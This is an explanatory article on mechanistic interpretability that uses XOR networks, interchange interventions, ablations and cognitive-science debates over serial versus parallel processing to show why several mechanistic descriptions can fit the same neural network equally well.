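# Choosing among equivalent mechanistic descriptions of neural network computation

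## What it means for two descriptions of a network to be equivalent

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to work out how a neural network computes its outputs by studying the numbers inside the network as well as its inputs and outputs. The result is usually an algorithm that the network supposedly carries out. Two such algorithms can produce the same output for every input but use different intermediate steps.

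The logical function XOR ("exclusive or") is a small example. It takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One formula for it is (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b), which means that at least one input is 1, but not both. Another is (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a), which means that either a alone is 1 or b alone is. The table works through the first formula as "not-both" and the second as "one-alone".

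| a | b | a OR b | a AND b | Not-both output | a AND NOT b | b AND NOT a | One-alone output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output columns match in every row, but the intermediate columns differ. In the not-both formula, the inputs (0,1) and (1,0) produce the same pair of intermediate values, so these values don't show which input was on. The one-alone formula gives different pairs for those two inputs, but it gives a pair of zeros for both (0,0) and (1,1). A device's intermediate values might therefore show which formula it follows, which its outputs alone cannot do.

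### Neurons, layers and circuits

A neural network is a chain of layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights set in training, adds the results, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. One common function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves other sums unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation for a given network input. The layers between input and output are hidden layers, and their activations are the internal states that a description has to account for.

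Two hidden neurons are enough for XOR, and there is more than one way to arrange them:

- The counting network has h₁ = max(0, a + b) and h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1), and its output is h₁ − 2h₂.
- The difference network has g₁ = max(0, a − b) and g₂ = max(0, b − a), and its output is g₁ + g₂.

In both networks, an output above ½ counts as 1 and anything else as 0. The counting network follows the not-both formula because h₁ is positive when at least one input is on, and h₂ is positive only when both are. The difference network follows the one-alone formula.

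Language models are far larger and have a different layout, the transformer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe it as a running sum. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. Every layer adds to this vector the output of its attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and the output of a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of ordinary neurons that works on one token at a time. Leaving normalisation aside, the stream after layer ℓ is h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ. A single neuron in such a model often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers also look for concepts in directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons. They call an internal pattern a "feature" if it tracks a concept and affects the behaviour that goes with it.

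A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. Its nodes can be attention heads, MLPs, neurons or features, and its edges represent the flow of information between them. Some researchers look for the smallest circuit that preserves performance on a set of similar questions, while others trace the circuit behind the answer to a single prompt. Either way, a circuit is mostly a claim about where something happens, so a list of twelve attention heads, for example, doesn't specify what the heads compute.

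### Algorithm, location and alignment map

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) splits a mechanistic explanation into a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", its location in the network, with an alignment map to connect them. A mechanistic description therefore has three parts, and each can be wrong while the others are right. The algorithm specifies which intermediate quantities exist and how each depends on the others. The location specifies which neurons or directions carry each quantity. The alignment map translates activations into values of those quantities.

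For the counting network, the algorithm is the not-both formula. The location assigns a OR b to h₁ and a AND b to h₂. The map sends h₁ = 0 to 0 and both h₁ = 1 and h₁ = 2 to 1, and it leaves h₂ unchanged.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the general mathematical form. Each variable of the algorithm gets its own group of neurons, with no overlap between groups, and one leftover group holds the neurons that the description ignores. The map may leave some activations without a translation. Méloux and colleagues add a consistency condition, which requires that running the network for one step and then translating gives the same value as translating first and then running the algorithm for one step.

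How we map a unit's values to a variable matters as much as which unit we choose. In the counting network, h₁ equals 2 exactly when both inputs are on, so a map that reads 2 as 1 and everything else as 0 gives the correct value of a AND b on all four inputs. But the network does not use h₁ as a AND b, because a larger h₁ raises the output, while in the not-both formula a AND b should lower it. Changing h₁ and observing the output exposes this mistake, which recorded values alone cannot reveal. The one-alone formula is easier to rule out here. Its variables must distinguish (0,1) from (1,0), but h₁ and h₂ have the same values on both inputs, so no map from this hidden layer can supply those variables.

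### Interventions and ablations

An intervention sets an internal state to a chosen value and lets the rest of the computation run. In an interchange intervention, that value comes from another input. The experimenter records the activation at some location while the network runs on a source input, then runs the network on a base input and replaces the activation there with the recorded one. The experimenter also runs the algorithm on the base input, with the corresponding variable set to the value it takes on the source input. If the description is right, the network and the algorithm then give the same output.

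The base input (0,1) and the source input (1,0) both give an output of 1. Under the not-both formula, they also have the same intermediate values, so swapping those values between them cannot change the output. Under the one-alone formula, b AND NOT a is 1 on the base and 0 on the source. Replacing the base's value with the source's makes both intermediate values 0, so the formula predicts an output of 0, which neither input gives by itself. The two small networks match these predictions. Swaps between these inputs do nothing in the counting network, while overwriting g₂ in the difference network drops the output from 1 to 0.

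Geiger and colleagues work through a larger case. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is True when both pairs match or both fail to match. The obvious algorithm compares the shapes in each pair, then compares the two results. They set the weights of a small network by hand so that four neurons in the first hidden layer carry the first comparison and four others carry the second. The base input (triangle, triangle, triangle, square) and the source input (square, triangle, triangle, triangle) both give False, because in each, one pair matches and the other does not. Replacing the base's first comparison with the source's makes both comparisons negative, so the algorithm's answer becomes True. Swapping the values of the four corresponding neurons changes the network's answer to True as well. The match holds for all 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and all 531,441 combinations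 with two sources, as expected in a network built to implement the algorithm. In trained networks the match is usually partial, and researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps that give the predicted output.

Researchers who study language models often call this operation activation patching. Geiger and colleagues treat the two terms as synonyms, though some researchers use "patching" for almost any overwriting of activations.

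An ablation is an intervention that takes a component out to see what breaks, much as neuroscientists study lesions. A component's activation has to be something, so taking it out means writing another number in its place:

- Zero ablation writes 0.
- Mean ablation writes the component's average over a set of inputs.
- Resampling ablation writes the activation from some other input.

In the counting network, h₂ is 0 on three inputs and 1 on the fourth. Replacing h₂ with its mean sets it to ¼, a value no input produces, whereas resampling sets it to 0 or 1. Resampling is in effect an interchange intervention without an algorithm to predict the result.

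The choice of replacement value can reverse a conclusion. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave the language model Qwen3-0.6B ten two-option questions about capital cities and measured the margin, the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong options. Zero ablation of twelve selected MLP neurons cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons had almost no effect. By the usual standard, the selected group matters to the answer. But the margin barely moved when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with their averages or with their values from other capital questions. The activations were nearly constant, with a typical size of about 2.5 and a typical deviation of about 0.12 between questions. Zeroing had removed a steady signal that the model relies on, and nothing suggests that the signal carried information about any particular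 city. The experiment covered only one small model and ten questions, but the explanation is simple arithmetic and could apply to a network of any size.

Patching is a stricter test, because the new value should push the output in a specific direction. Yavuz also used two-step questions, including one whose answer is Scar and which requires first working out that the main character of *The Lion King* is Simba. Copying twelve neurons' activations from the matching one-step question, such as the one about the main character, made Qwen3-1.7B prefer the intermediate answer in 10 of 11 such chains, while copying random neurons' activations never did. But activations from an unrelated chain also cut the margin by about 85% at the median, with a very wide range of uncertainty, so some of the effect is just disruption.

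An ablation can show whether a network uses a concept, as Geiger and colleagues note, but not how. This limits its value for choosing between descriptions, because the same component often matters in both but has a different role in each.

### Same outputs, same algorithm, same place

Two descriptions are input-output equivalent, or weakly equivalent, when they give the same output for every input considered. Descriptions that are equivalent on one set of inputs may differ on a larger set. For example, the counting network and the difference network agree on the four input pairs that XOR covers, but when both inputs are ½, the counting network outputs 1 and the difference network outputs 0.

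Two networks can behave identically but work by different mechanisms. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, and a feed-forward chain with exactly the same relation between input and output at the delay at which they respond. No number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay can tell the two apart. Recording interior units can, though it takes several trials because the units are noisy. Recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so after about four. Explanation methods that use only outputs cannot detect such differences. LIME, for example, fits a simple, readable model to a network's outputs near one input, so it gives identical explanations for any two networks with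 identical behaviour.

Two descriptions are equivalent in a stronger sense if they specify the same algorithm, which means they also share their intermediate variables and the way each variable depends on the others. The not-both and one-alone formulas are not equivalent in this sense. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn's "strong equivalence" also requires the same basic operations.

A still stricter standard requires the same algorithm in the same place. Two researchers might both propose the not-both formula but locate a AND b in different neurons. Méloux and colleagues count such descriptions as incompatible because they imply different causal routes from input to output. Anyone who plans to edit the network has reason to agree, since the choice of description would determine which neurons they edit. But a network may contain two working copies of the same calculation, in which case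 each description is true of one part and false only if taken to cover the whole network.

Experiments have found that where a computation happens can vary both between networks and within one. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks to track parity, which extends XOR to a longer sequence (is the number of 1s so far odd?). All 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer, meaning that swapping those units changed the output as predicted more than 90% of the time. The set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Because these are separate networks, the result shows that behaviour does not determine the circuit, but it doesn't show whether one network admits several descriptions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) addresses that question more directly. It reports that circuit searches under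 varied inputs, in Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, returned circuits that differed in structure but were functionally interchangeable. Circuits that are interchangeable as wholes plausibly run the same algorithm, but confirming this would require testing the steps inside each.

The three relations correspond roughly to the levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for studying the brain. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) explain these levels with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it might store numbers in decimal form, add the last digits first and carry to the next column, or it might use binary. At the implementation level, gears or silicon circuits perform the addition. Two registers that always show the same total are alike at the computational level but may differ at the other two.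 Having the same outputs matches the computational level only loosely, because Marr's computational level also covers the purpose of the calculation. Findings at one level narrow the options at the next. For instance, if each layer of a network performs one logical step, a three-layer network cannot run a formula that needs four steps in a row. The alignment map connects the algorithmic level to the implementation level.

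### Rivals and levels of detail

Descriptions can also differ without conflicting. "The register adds" and "the register adds column by column and carries" are both true, but the second is more detailed. Geiger and colleagues show that moving from a detailed description to a coarser one is always some combination of three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. The map for the counting network used the last operation to merge h₁ = 1 and h₁ = 2, so "h₁ counts the inputs that are on" and "h₁ carries a OR b" are compatible.

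Their longer example is bubble sort, which sorts a list by passing through it repeatedly and swapping neighbours that are out of order. The full description has a variable for every comparison and for every number on its way up the list. Removing those variables leaves the state of the list after each pass. Merging the passes then gives each position in the list one variable that holds its whole history. Merging the values of those variables so that only the final entry counts leaves a description with just an unsorted list as input and a sorted list as output. All four descriptions are true of the same process. But if coarsening merges values that have different effects later in the process, the resulting description no longer predicts what the system does.

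No such operation turns one XOR formula into the other. The not-both variables take the same values on (0,1) and (1,0), so the one-alone variables can't be computed from them, and the one-alone variables take the same values on (0,0) and (1,1), so a AND b can't be computed from them. Neither formula is a coarser version of the other, so if two people propose them for the same stage of the same network, at most one is fully right about that stage's variables. Descriptions like these are rivals because they give the same outputs and are meant to have the same level of detail, but differ on the network's internal steps or where those steps take place.

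### The order of work

The first step in choosing among descriptions is to look for alternatives, because a description that passes every test may still have an equally good alternative that nobody has written down. The second is to check that the candidates differ in more than notation or level of detail. Two descriptions differ only in notation if, for example, one uses 1 wherever the other uses 0 for the same variable. The last step is to test the candidates with interventions for which they predict different results, such as the swap between (0,1) and (1,0).

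Several candidate descriptions may pass the same test. Méloux and colleagues trained a small network on XOR and found that two different algorithms both matched it perfectly under interchange interventions. The descriptions that pass then need comparing on other grounds, such as their length and how much error they leave. If that does not separate them either, the result to report is the list of remaining descriptions, along with the internal steps and locations on which they disagree.

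## Why the choice is harder for neural networks than for cognitive models

Psychologists faced the problem of equivalent descriptions decades before anyone tried to interpret a language model. A cognitive model is a proposed series of mental steps a person goes through in a task, such as checking whether a word was on a memorised list. Early evidence for these models was mostly people's answers, errors and response times, which very different models could fit. Cognitive scientists responded by limiting what a model may contain. Descriptions of neural networks have fewer such limits, although researchers can examine a network's internal states far more closely than a person's.

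### Changing the representation and the process together

In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about what the mind stores when someone pictures an object. Some thought it was a picture-like array of points, while others thought it was a set of propositions, or abstract statements about the object's parts and how they fit together. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour alone could not settle the disagreement, because a theorist who changes the representation can also change the process that uses it so that the predicted behaviour stays the same.

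His proof splits a model into three processes. Encoding, E, turns a stimulus S into an internal state. Transformation, T, turns one internal state into another. Decoding, D, turns a state into a response. Now suppose a second model uses different internal states, and a one-to-one function f translates each state of the original model into a state of the second. If f has an inverse, f⁻¹, that can also be computed, these processes make the second model mimic the original:

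- E*(S) = f(E(S))
- T*(y) = f(T(f⁻¹(y)))
- D*(y) = D(f⁻¹(y))

The mimic's transformation, T*, converts a state back into its original form, applies the original transformation, T, and converts the result into the mimic's form. The original model goes from x to T(x), while the mimic goes from f(x) to f(T(x)), and both end with the same response. They also go through the same number of steps, so their response times match as long as each step of the mimic can take the same time as the original step.

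Anderson applied this to an experiment by Cooper and Shepard, in which people saw a tilted letter and decided whether it was normal or a mirror image. In his picture model, the letter is a grid of 1s and 0s, which the mind rotates by a small angle at a time until the letter is upright and can be compared with a stored one. In his propositional model, the letter is a list of line segments with their lengths and angles. Following the formula for T* literally would mean rebuilding the grid, rotating it and converting it back into a list at every step. But rotation changes only the letter's angle to its axis, so the propositional model can adjust that one number a little at a time. Both models take longer when the tilt is larger. Anderson thought the propositional model was more plausible.

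The proof requires f to preserve every distinction between the original states. The two XOR formulas have the same outputs but don't meet this condition, because each merges inputs that the other keeps apart. Anderson's mimics are therefore only some of the models that produce a given set of outputs.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions. Among other things, he disputed the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of competing theories. A compensating process can also be contrived. For example, it may need some steps to run implausibly fast, or it may work for letters but fail on other tasks. Anderson agreed that the difference between two models becomes almost meaningless if their operations match one for one.

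Anderson also asked whether anything besides behaviour could decide the issue. A single code for words and pictures would be more parsimonious, since one set of laws would cover both, but several codes would be more efficient. INTERLISP's designers, for example, had added arrays and strings to a list-based programming language because lists handled some kinds of information too slowly. He thought such considerations might show whether the mind has more than one code, but not what each code is like. Determining that would take decisive physiological evidence, which nobody had.

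### Serial and parallel models with the same response times

Psychologists have used response times to infer how people carry out mental tasks. In a memory search experiment, a person memorises a short list and then says whether a test item was on it. In 1966, the psychologist Saul Sternberg found that the average response time rose in a straight line with the length of the list, and he concluded that people compare the test item with the listed ones one at a time. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, explains why the straight line doesn't establish that the comparisons happen one at a time.

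Suppose a comparison takes 40 milliseconds (ms) on average, everything else takes 400 ms, and the person always checks the whole list. Comparison times vary randomly, and an unfinished comparison is equally likely to finish at any moment, however long it has been running. Here are three possible models:

- In the serial model, comparisons run one after another at full speed.
- In the parallel model with unlimited capacity, all comparisons start together, each at full speed, and the response waits for the slowest.
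- In the parallel model with fixed capacity, all comparisons start together but share the processing power of one. When a comparison finishes, its share passes to the others.

The serial model takes 400 + 40n ms on average for n items, and the unlimited model takes 400 + 40(1 + ½ + … + 1/n) ms. In the fixed-capacity model, when k comparisons are unfinished, each runs at 1/k of full speed. The average wait until one of them finishes is therefore always 40 ms, and the total is 400 + 40n ms, the same as in the serial model.

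| List length | Serial | Parallel, unlimited capacity | Parallel, fixed capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 ms | 440 ms | 440 ms |
| 2 | 480 ms | 460 ms | 480 ms |
| 3 | 520 ms | 473 ms | 520 ms |
| 4 | 560 ms | 483 ms | 560 ms |

Sternberg's straight line rules out the parallel model with unlimited capacity. It can't distinguish the serial model from the parallel model with limited capacity, because both predict the same average and spread of response times. Townsend and others proved equivalences of this kind for wide classes of models in the 1970s.

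Townsend mainly argued, however, that better experiments can often distinguish serial from parallel processing. One method compares accuracy when five items appear together for 200 ms with accuracy when each appears alone for 200 ms. A serial process has only about 40 ms for each item when they appear together, so accuracy should fall. An unlimited parallel process has 200 ms for each item either way. Equal accuracy is therefore evidence against serial processing, and two early experiments supported parallel processing. A fall in accuracy is less informative, because a parallel process that divides a fixed capacity among five items also gives each the equivalent of 40 ms.

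Another idea is to interrupt the process, because a parallel process may leave several items partly finished, whereas a serial one leaves at most one. Townsend and a colleague looked for signs of partly finished items by asking people for a second answer about each item. The results of a pilot study fitted the loosest version of the serial hypothesis but were hard to reconcile with stricter versions.

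### How cognitive scientists narrow the field

Pylyshyn's answer was to fix the set of basic operations in advance. This set is the functional architecture that strongly equivalent systems must share, as Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) explain in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*. Fixing it restricts the compensating processes in Anderson's proof. If rotation isn't a basic operation, for example, a model has to rotate a grid through smaller steps, which take time and may show up in people's response times. A fixed architecture therefore rules out models that need unavailable operations or too many steps, though several algorithms built from the permitted operations may remain.

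Richardson and colleagues consider Pylyshyn's strong equivalence too strict for comparing a transformer with a brain, but their objection doesn't apply to two descriptions of one network, because both describe the same hardware. The choice between them is still hard because a transformer's basic operations are multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions, which can be combined into a great many algorithms.

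Experimenters use Sternberg's additive factors method, published in 1969, to look for separate stages. They pick two factors that should each slow a different stage. For example, blurring the new item might slow perception, while lengthening the list might slow comparison. If the stages run one after the other, the two delays add up. When one factor's effect depended on the other, Sternberg inferred that both act on the same stage. Additive delays therefore count against a model in which both factors slow the same stage.

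The method assumed that stages run in series. Townsend, working with Nozawa and others, showed what other arrangements predict. Suppose two processes take 100 ms each, and a different factor slows each one to 150 ms.

| Arrangement | Neither slowed | One slowed | Both slowed | Difference from additive delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In series | 200 ms | 250 ms | 300 ms | 0 |
| In parallel, both must finish | 100 ms | 150 ms | 150 ms | −50 ms |
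| In parallel, the first to finish triggers the response | 100 ms | 100 ms | 150 ms | +50 ms |

A positive or negative difference rules out a simple series of separate stages. A difference of zero rules out both parallel arrangements, but only if the processes are independent. If they shared a fixed pool of capacity that was never idle, the total time would depend only on the total work, and the delays would add up as they do in series. The test also requires each factor to affect only one process.

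A cognitive architecture also specifies the parts of the mind and how they communicate. In ACT-R, which grew out of Anderson's own work, separate modules handle functions such as vision, memory and movement. Each module communicates with the rest through a buffer that holds one small piece of information, called a chunk. A central system of if-then rules can respond only to what is in the buffers, and only one rule fires at a time, roughly every 50 ms.

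To work out 3 + 4 + 2, an ACT-R model can retrieve the fact that 3 + 4 = 7, move the 7 to another buffer, and then retrieve 7 + 2 = 9. It can't retrieve 3 + 4 = 7 and 4 + 2 = 6 at the same time, because the memory buffer holds only one fact. A rule also can't use a retrieval before it finishes. As interfaces between modules, the buffers rule out any algorithm that needs more information than they can carry. An experimenter can also use them to work out where each intermediate result should be.

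### What a transformer lacks

Budding and Zednik (2024), in *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?*, argue that mechanistic interpretability is already a kind of cognitive modelling, because it looks for models that fit both a system's behaviour and its internal structure. One of their examples is a network that adds three numbers, X, Y and Z. A natural algorithm adds X and Y to get a subtotal and then adds Z, but another adds Y and Z first. In the cognitive architecture ACT-R, the subtotal would have to pass through a buffer, but a transformer doesn't require this.

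*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the residual stream as a shared communication channel through which a component can affect any later component. The small language model Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP. That makes 234 components with about 26,500 possible direct links between them, compared with 233 links if they formed a simple chain.

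Suppose an early component adds X and Y and writes the subtotal to the residual stream. If X and Y also stay in the stream, a later component could add Z to the subtotal, or it could ignore the subtotal and add X, Y and Z directly. Finding the subtotal therefore doesn't show that the network uses it. The stream also doesn't record which component wrote what. If two components write 3 and 4 in the same direction, later components receive 7, just as they would from 5 and 2. Each component's weights make it more sensitive to some directions than others, so there may be a narrow channel between two components, but training creates that channel and researchers have to find it.

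The set of candidates grows again because variables need not sit on single neurons. Imagine a layer with three neurons that carry X, Y and Z, followed by a neuron that adds them. No single neuron carries a subtotal, but combinations of neurons do. Take the base input (2, 3, 4) and the source input (5, 1, 2):

- X + Y is 5 on the base and 6 on the source. Raising the first two neurons by ½ each changes this subtotal to 6 and the output to 10. The algorithm that adds X and Y first predicts the same result, 6 + 4.
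- Y + Z is 7 on the base and 3 on the source. Lowering the last two neurons by 2 each changes this subtotal to 3 and the output to 5. The algorithm that adds Y and Z first predicts the same result, 2 + 3.

Both algorithms pass every swap of this kind, although the network computes neither subtotal before the final addition. Passing therefore shows that the layer contains the combination each algorithm needs, but doesn't show that the network has already added two of the numbers. Neither subtotal would be found in this layer if each variable had to sit on a single neuron. Choosing directions is much like choosing f in Anderson's proof, and allowing nonlinear alignment maps adds even more candidates.

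Researchers can't easily avoid this choice by using single neurons as the units of description, because networks can represent more features than they have dimensions. This is called superposition. Two neurons could carry three features, A, B and C, if the features' directions were 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). These directions sum to zero, so increasing all three features by the same amount leaves the activations unchanged. For example, strengths of 0, 1 and 1 give activations of (−1, 0), and so do strengths of 1, 2 and 2. A description in which A is absent and one in which it is present can therefore both fit the same activations. Researchers usually prefer the description with fewer active features, which is often reasonable but requires an extra assumption that they can't infer from the activations.

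Finally, some components can compensate when another is removed, which researchers call self-repair. Suppose component P writes the subtotal X + Y to the stream, and component Q then writes whatever part of it is missing. Normally Q writes 0. If a researcher removes P, Q writes the whole subtotal and the output stays the same. Removing Q also changes nothing, and only removing both changes the output. These single removals therefore can't distinguish a description without P from one without Q, even though P normally writes the whole subtotal.

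### Removing another task's circuit

Attention heads and MLPs might still behave like modules, even though the design doesn't require it. Li and Subramani tested this on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, two that involve finding information in the prompt, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. They used five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, each with roughly two to four billion parameters.

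For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much every component contributed to the answer and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the components they kept in at least half of the examples. They then set that circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new questions. They repeated this with individual MLP neurons instead of whole components.

If a circuit is specific to a task, removing it should hurt performance on that task more than removing other tasks' circuits does. Li and Subramani measured the drop in performance from removing the task's own circuit, minus the average drop from removing each of the other five. For circuits made of whole components, the difference was 0.7 percentage points under one method of estimating contributions (EAP-IG) and 5.4 points under another (RelP). For circuits made of neurons, it was 29.4 and 26.8 points.

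The overlap between circuits helps explain this. Component-level circuits shared many parts even when the tasks were unrelated. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. Neuron-level circuits shared almost nothing, except the circuits for the two sets of science questions, which come from the same benchmark.

Neurons are not an easy replacement for modules, though, because the important ones vary from question to question. Under EAP-IG, the task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of a single example's circuit when the parts were whole components, but only 3.9% when they were neurons. Changing the method also altered the circuit more than changing the task did. On a scale from 0 (no shared parts) to 1 (identical circuits), EAP-IG and RelP scored only 0.23 for component-level circuits of the same task, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks scored 0.56.

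Sternberg's method depends on factors that affect only one stage. These results suggest that removing whole components usually doesn't meet that condition. They also weaken the argument that two tasks must share an algorithm if they share components. But they don't show that several algorithms describe a task equally well. As Li and Subramani note, the shared components may do general work that every task needs.

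There were exceptions. Removing the components that the addition circuit did not share with the comparison circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. By contrast, removing the neuron-level circuit for indirect object identification (working out which of two named people received something) left accuracy on that task unchanged. Attention heads may perform most of the computation for this task, as they do in a well-known GPT-2 Small circuit, or other parts of the network may have compensated for the removed neurons. Zeroing activations can give misleading results, as Yavuz's capital-city experiment showed, but Li and Subramani's conclusions held when they used average activations instead.

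### Whether access makes up for missing interfaces

Cognitive modules are themselves hypotheses. Nobody has observed an ACT-R buffer directly. Requiring a strict interface of this kind reduces the number of candidate models whether or not the interface is real, and if it isn't, the requirement could rule out the correct model. Townsend warned that researchers soon accept a convenient assumption as fact, so they come to believe that processing is serial when they had only treated it as serial. Anderson made a similar complaint about the imagery debate, where claims of victory relied on unstated "ground rules" about which models to allow.

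Researchers know every weight in a neural network, and they can read any activation, change it and run the same input again. Anderson lacked this kind of direct observation. To find out whether a network compares list items in series or in parallel, for example, researchers could check after each layer whether the comparison results appear one by one or together. In the self-repair example, recording the outputs of P and Q in a normal run would show that P supplies the subtotal.

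But complete access to a system is not an explanation of it. In comparing brains and networks, he and colleagues point to the roundworm *C. elegans*. Scientists mapped all its neurons and connections, yet the map alone did not explain how the worm behaves. The comparison is limited, because researchers can learn much more from a network they can alter and rerun than from a wiring map. Still, reading a network's state produces a list of numbers, and someone has to decide which variables those numbers represent. Anderson imagined finding a grid on the brain's surface that matched a picture of an object, and he thought it would be excessive to doubt that the grid was a picture. Activations seldom have such an obvious reading. The three-neuron layer had two perfect readings even though it was fully observable.

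Budding and Zednik add that it is unclear how far specific functions can be assigned to specific parts of a network, and that for complex behaviour there may be too many candidate algorithms to check in practice.

Access to a network's internals can therefore make up for some of the missing interfaces, mainly where the candidate descriptions predict different results from the same change. In the network that writes X + Y to the residual stream, a researcher can wait until the subtotal is written, then overwrite X and Y but not the subtotal. If the output stays the same, later components must be using the subtotal, and if it changes to the new total, they are adding the numbers again. Nobody can do this to a person, but on a network it takes seconds. The researcher first has to find the directions that carry X, Y and the subtotal, and be able to change one without disturbing the others. In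 ACT-R, the buffers specify in advance where each value is held and whether it can be changed separately.

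## Finding the rival descriptions

Researchers usually judge a mechanistic description by a score, such as the share of inputs on which a circuit gives the same output as the whole network. A high score is a reason to prefer a description to those that score lower, but not to others with the same score, and researchers don't know how many of those exist until they look. Suppose a search returns one perfect circuit from a network that contains 85. All 85 have the same score, so the search's starting point or settings determined which one it returned.

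Published searches often stop after finding one description. Méloux and colleagues collected examples of papers that refer to "the circuit" for a task, and they knew of none that stated the assumption that the circuit is unique.

### Two orders of search

Researchers can look for either the algorithm or its location first.

In circuit-first search, which Méloux and colleagues call "where-then-what", the researcher removes parts of the network for as long as the output stays the same, then works out what the remaining parts compute. The usual measure is circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit and the network disagree. In algorithm-first search, or "what-then-where", the researcher starts with a written algorithm and looks for neurons or directions that could carry its variables. The usual measure for this search is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

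In the counting network for XOR, a circuit-first search would test each hidden neuron by removing it. Without h₂, the output for (1,1) is 2 when it should be 0, and without h₁ the output is never positive, so the circuit needs both. The researcher still has to interpret h₁, which fits a OR b or a AND b depending on which of its values count as 1. An algorithm-first search would start with the not-both formula and look for the neuron that carries each variable. A researcher who had thought only of the one-alone formula would find no neurons that carry its variables.

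Algorithm-first search works only if someone has written down the right candidate, and Méloux and colleagues note that no systematic method exists for choosing candidates. Circuit-first search doesn't have this problem, but it leaves interpretation until last, when the researcher may already have settled on one circuit.

### Every description of a small XOR network

Méloux and colleagues chose networks small enough to search exhaustively. One, trained on XOR, had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. Keeping or dropping each of its 18 connections gives 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible circuits. The researchers ran every circuit as a network of its own and found 85 that made no errors.

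They then interpreted each circuit one layer at a time. For each neuron, they listed every cut-off that would split its activations into 0s and 1s and recorded the logic gate each one produced. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each. For the algorithm-first search, they tested two candidate algorithms against every subset of neurons. Both fitted, with a combined 159 "perfect minimal mappings", which are alignment maps that have an IIA of 1 and are not nested inside another.

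The totals don't count swapping the labels 0 and 1 as a difference, but some interpretations are still very close to one another. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit from another XOR network of the same size. In one, the output neuron computes NOT p, and in another it computes q AND NOT p, where p and q are the two neurons that feed it. These gates differ only when p and q are both 0, which never happens on the four XOR inputs. If we treat interpretations as the same whenever they give every neuron the same value on all four inputs, the 24 become six, which do differ in the values they give to neurons. For instance, one first-layer neuron computes "not both" with a lower cut-off and "neither" with a higher one.

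Exhaustive search also ruled out candidates. For that second network, Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas for XOR that were at most three gates deep. Only four had a perfect mapping, with 12 mappings in total. All four are versions of the not-both formula, two with a redundant check, so the one-alone formula failed. The algorithm in this network was therefore much less ambiguous than you would expect from the total of 114,230 circuit interpretations, although its location remained uncertain.

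### Wider networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on networks of different widths. As the two hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which they found no valid description. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit figures are underestimates because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

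*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* reports the same effect of width in small networks trained on Boolean tasks. It also reports only a weak correlation between uniqueness and training methods that encourage sparsity, although one might expect such methods to leave fewer alternatives.

Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of descriptions for each one. Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer to compute between one and six logic gates in parallel. Both searches found significantly fewer descriptions per gate as the number of gates rose to four, with no significant change after that. This is probably because the gates compete for the same few neurons, leaving less spare capacity for alternatives. Language models perform far more tasks but are also far wider, and these experiments can't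 show which difference has the larger effect.

Noise in the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the average number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. The number of perfect mappings hardly changed. Méloux and colleagues even found several descriptions in untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute a logic gate.

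They also trained a larger network, with layers of 784, 128, 128, 3, 3, 3 and 1 neurons, to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They could search only the last four layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Any circuit that works in the earlier layers can be combined with any of these. The earlier layers taken whole are one such circuit, so the full network has at least 3,209. The search shows that rival circuits can exist in the final layers of a larger network. But it covered only 21 connections and left out 117,120, so it gives little evidence of how many rivals there are in the rest of the network.

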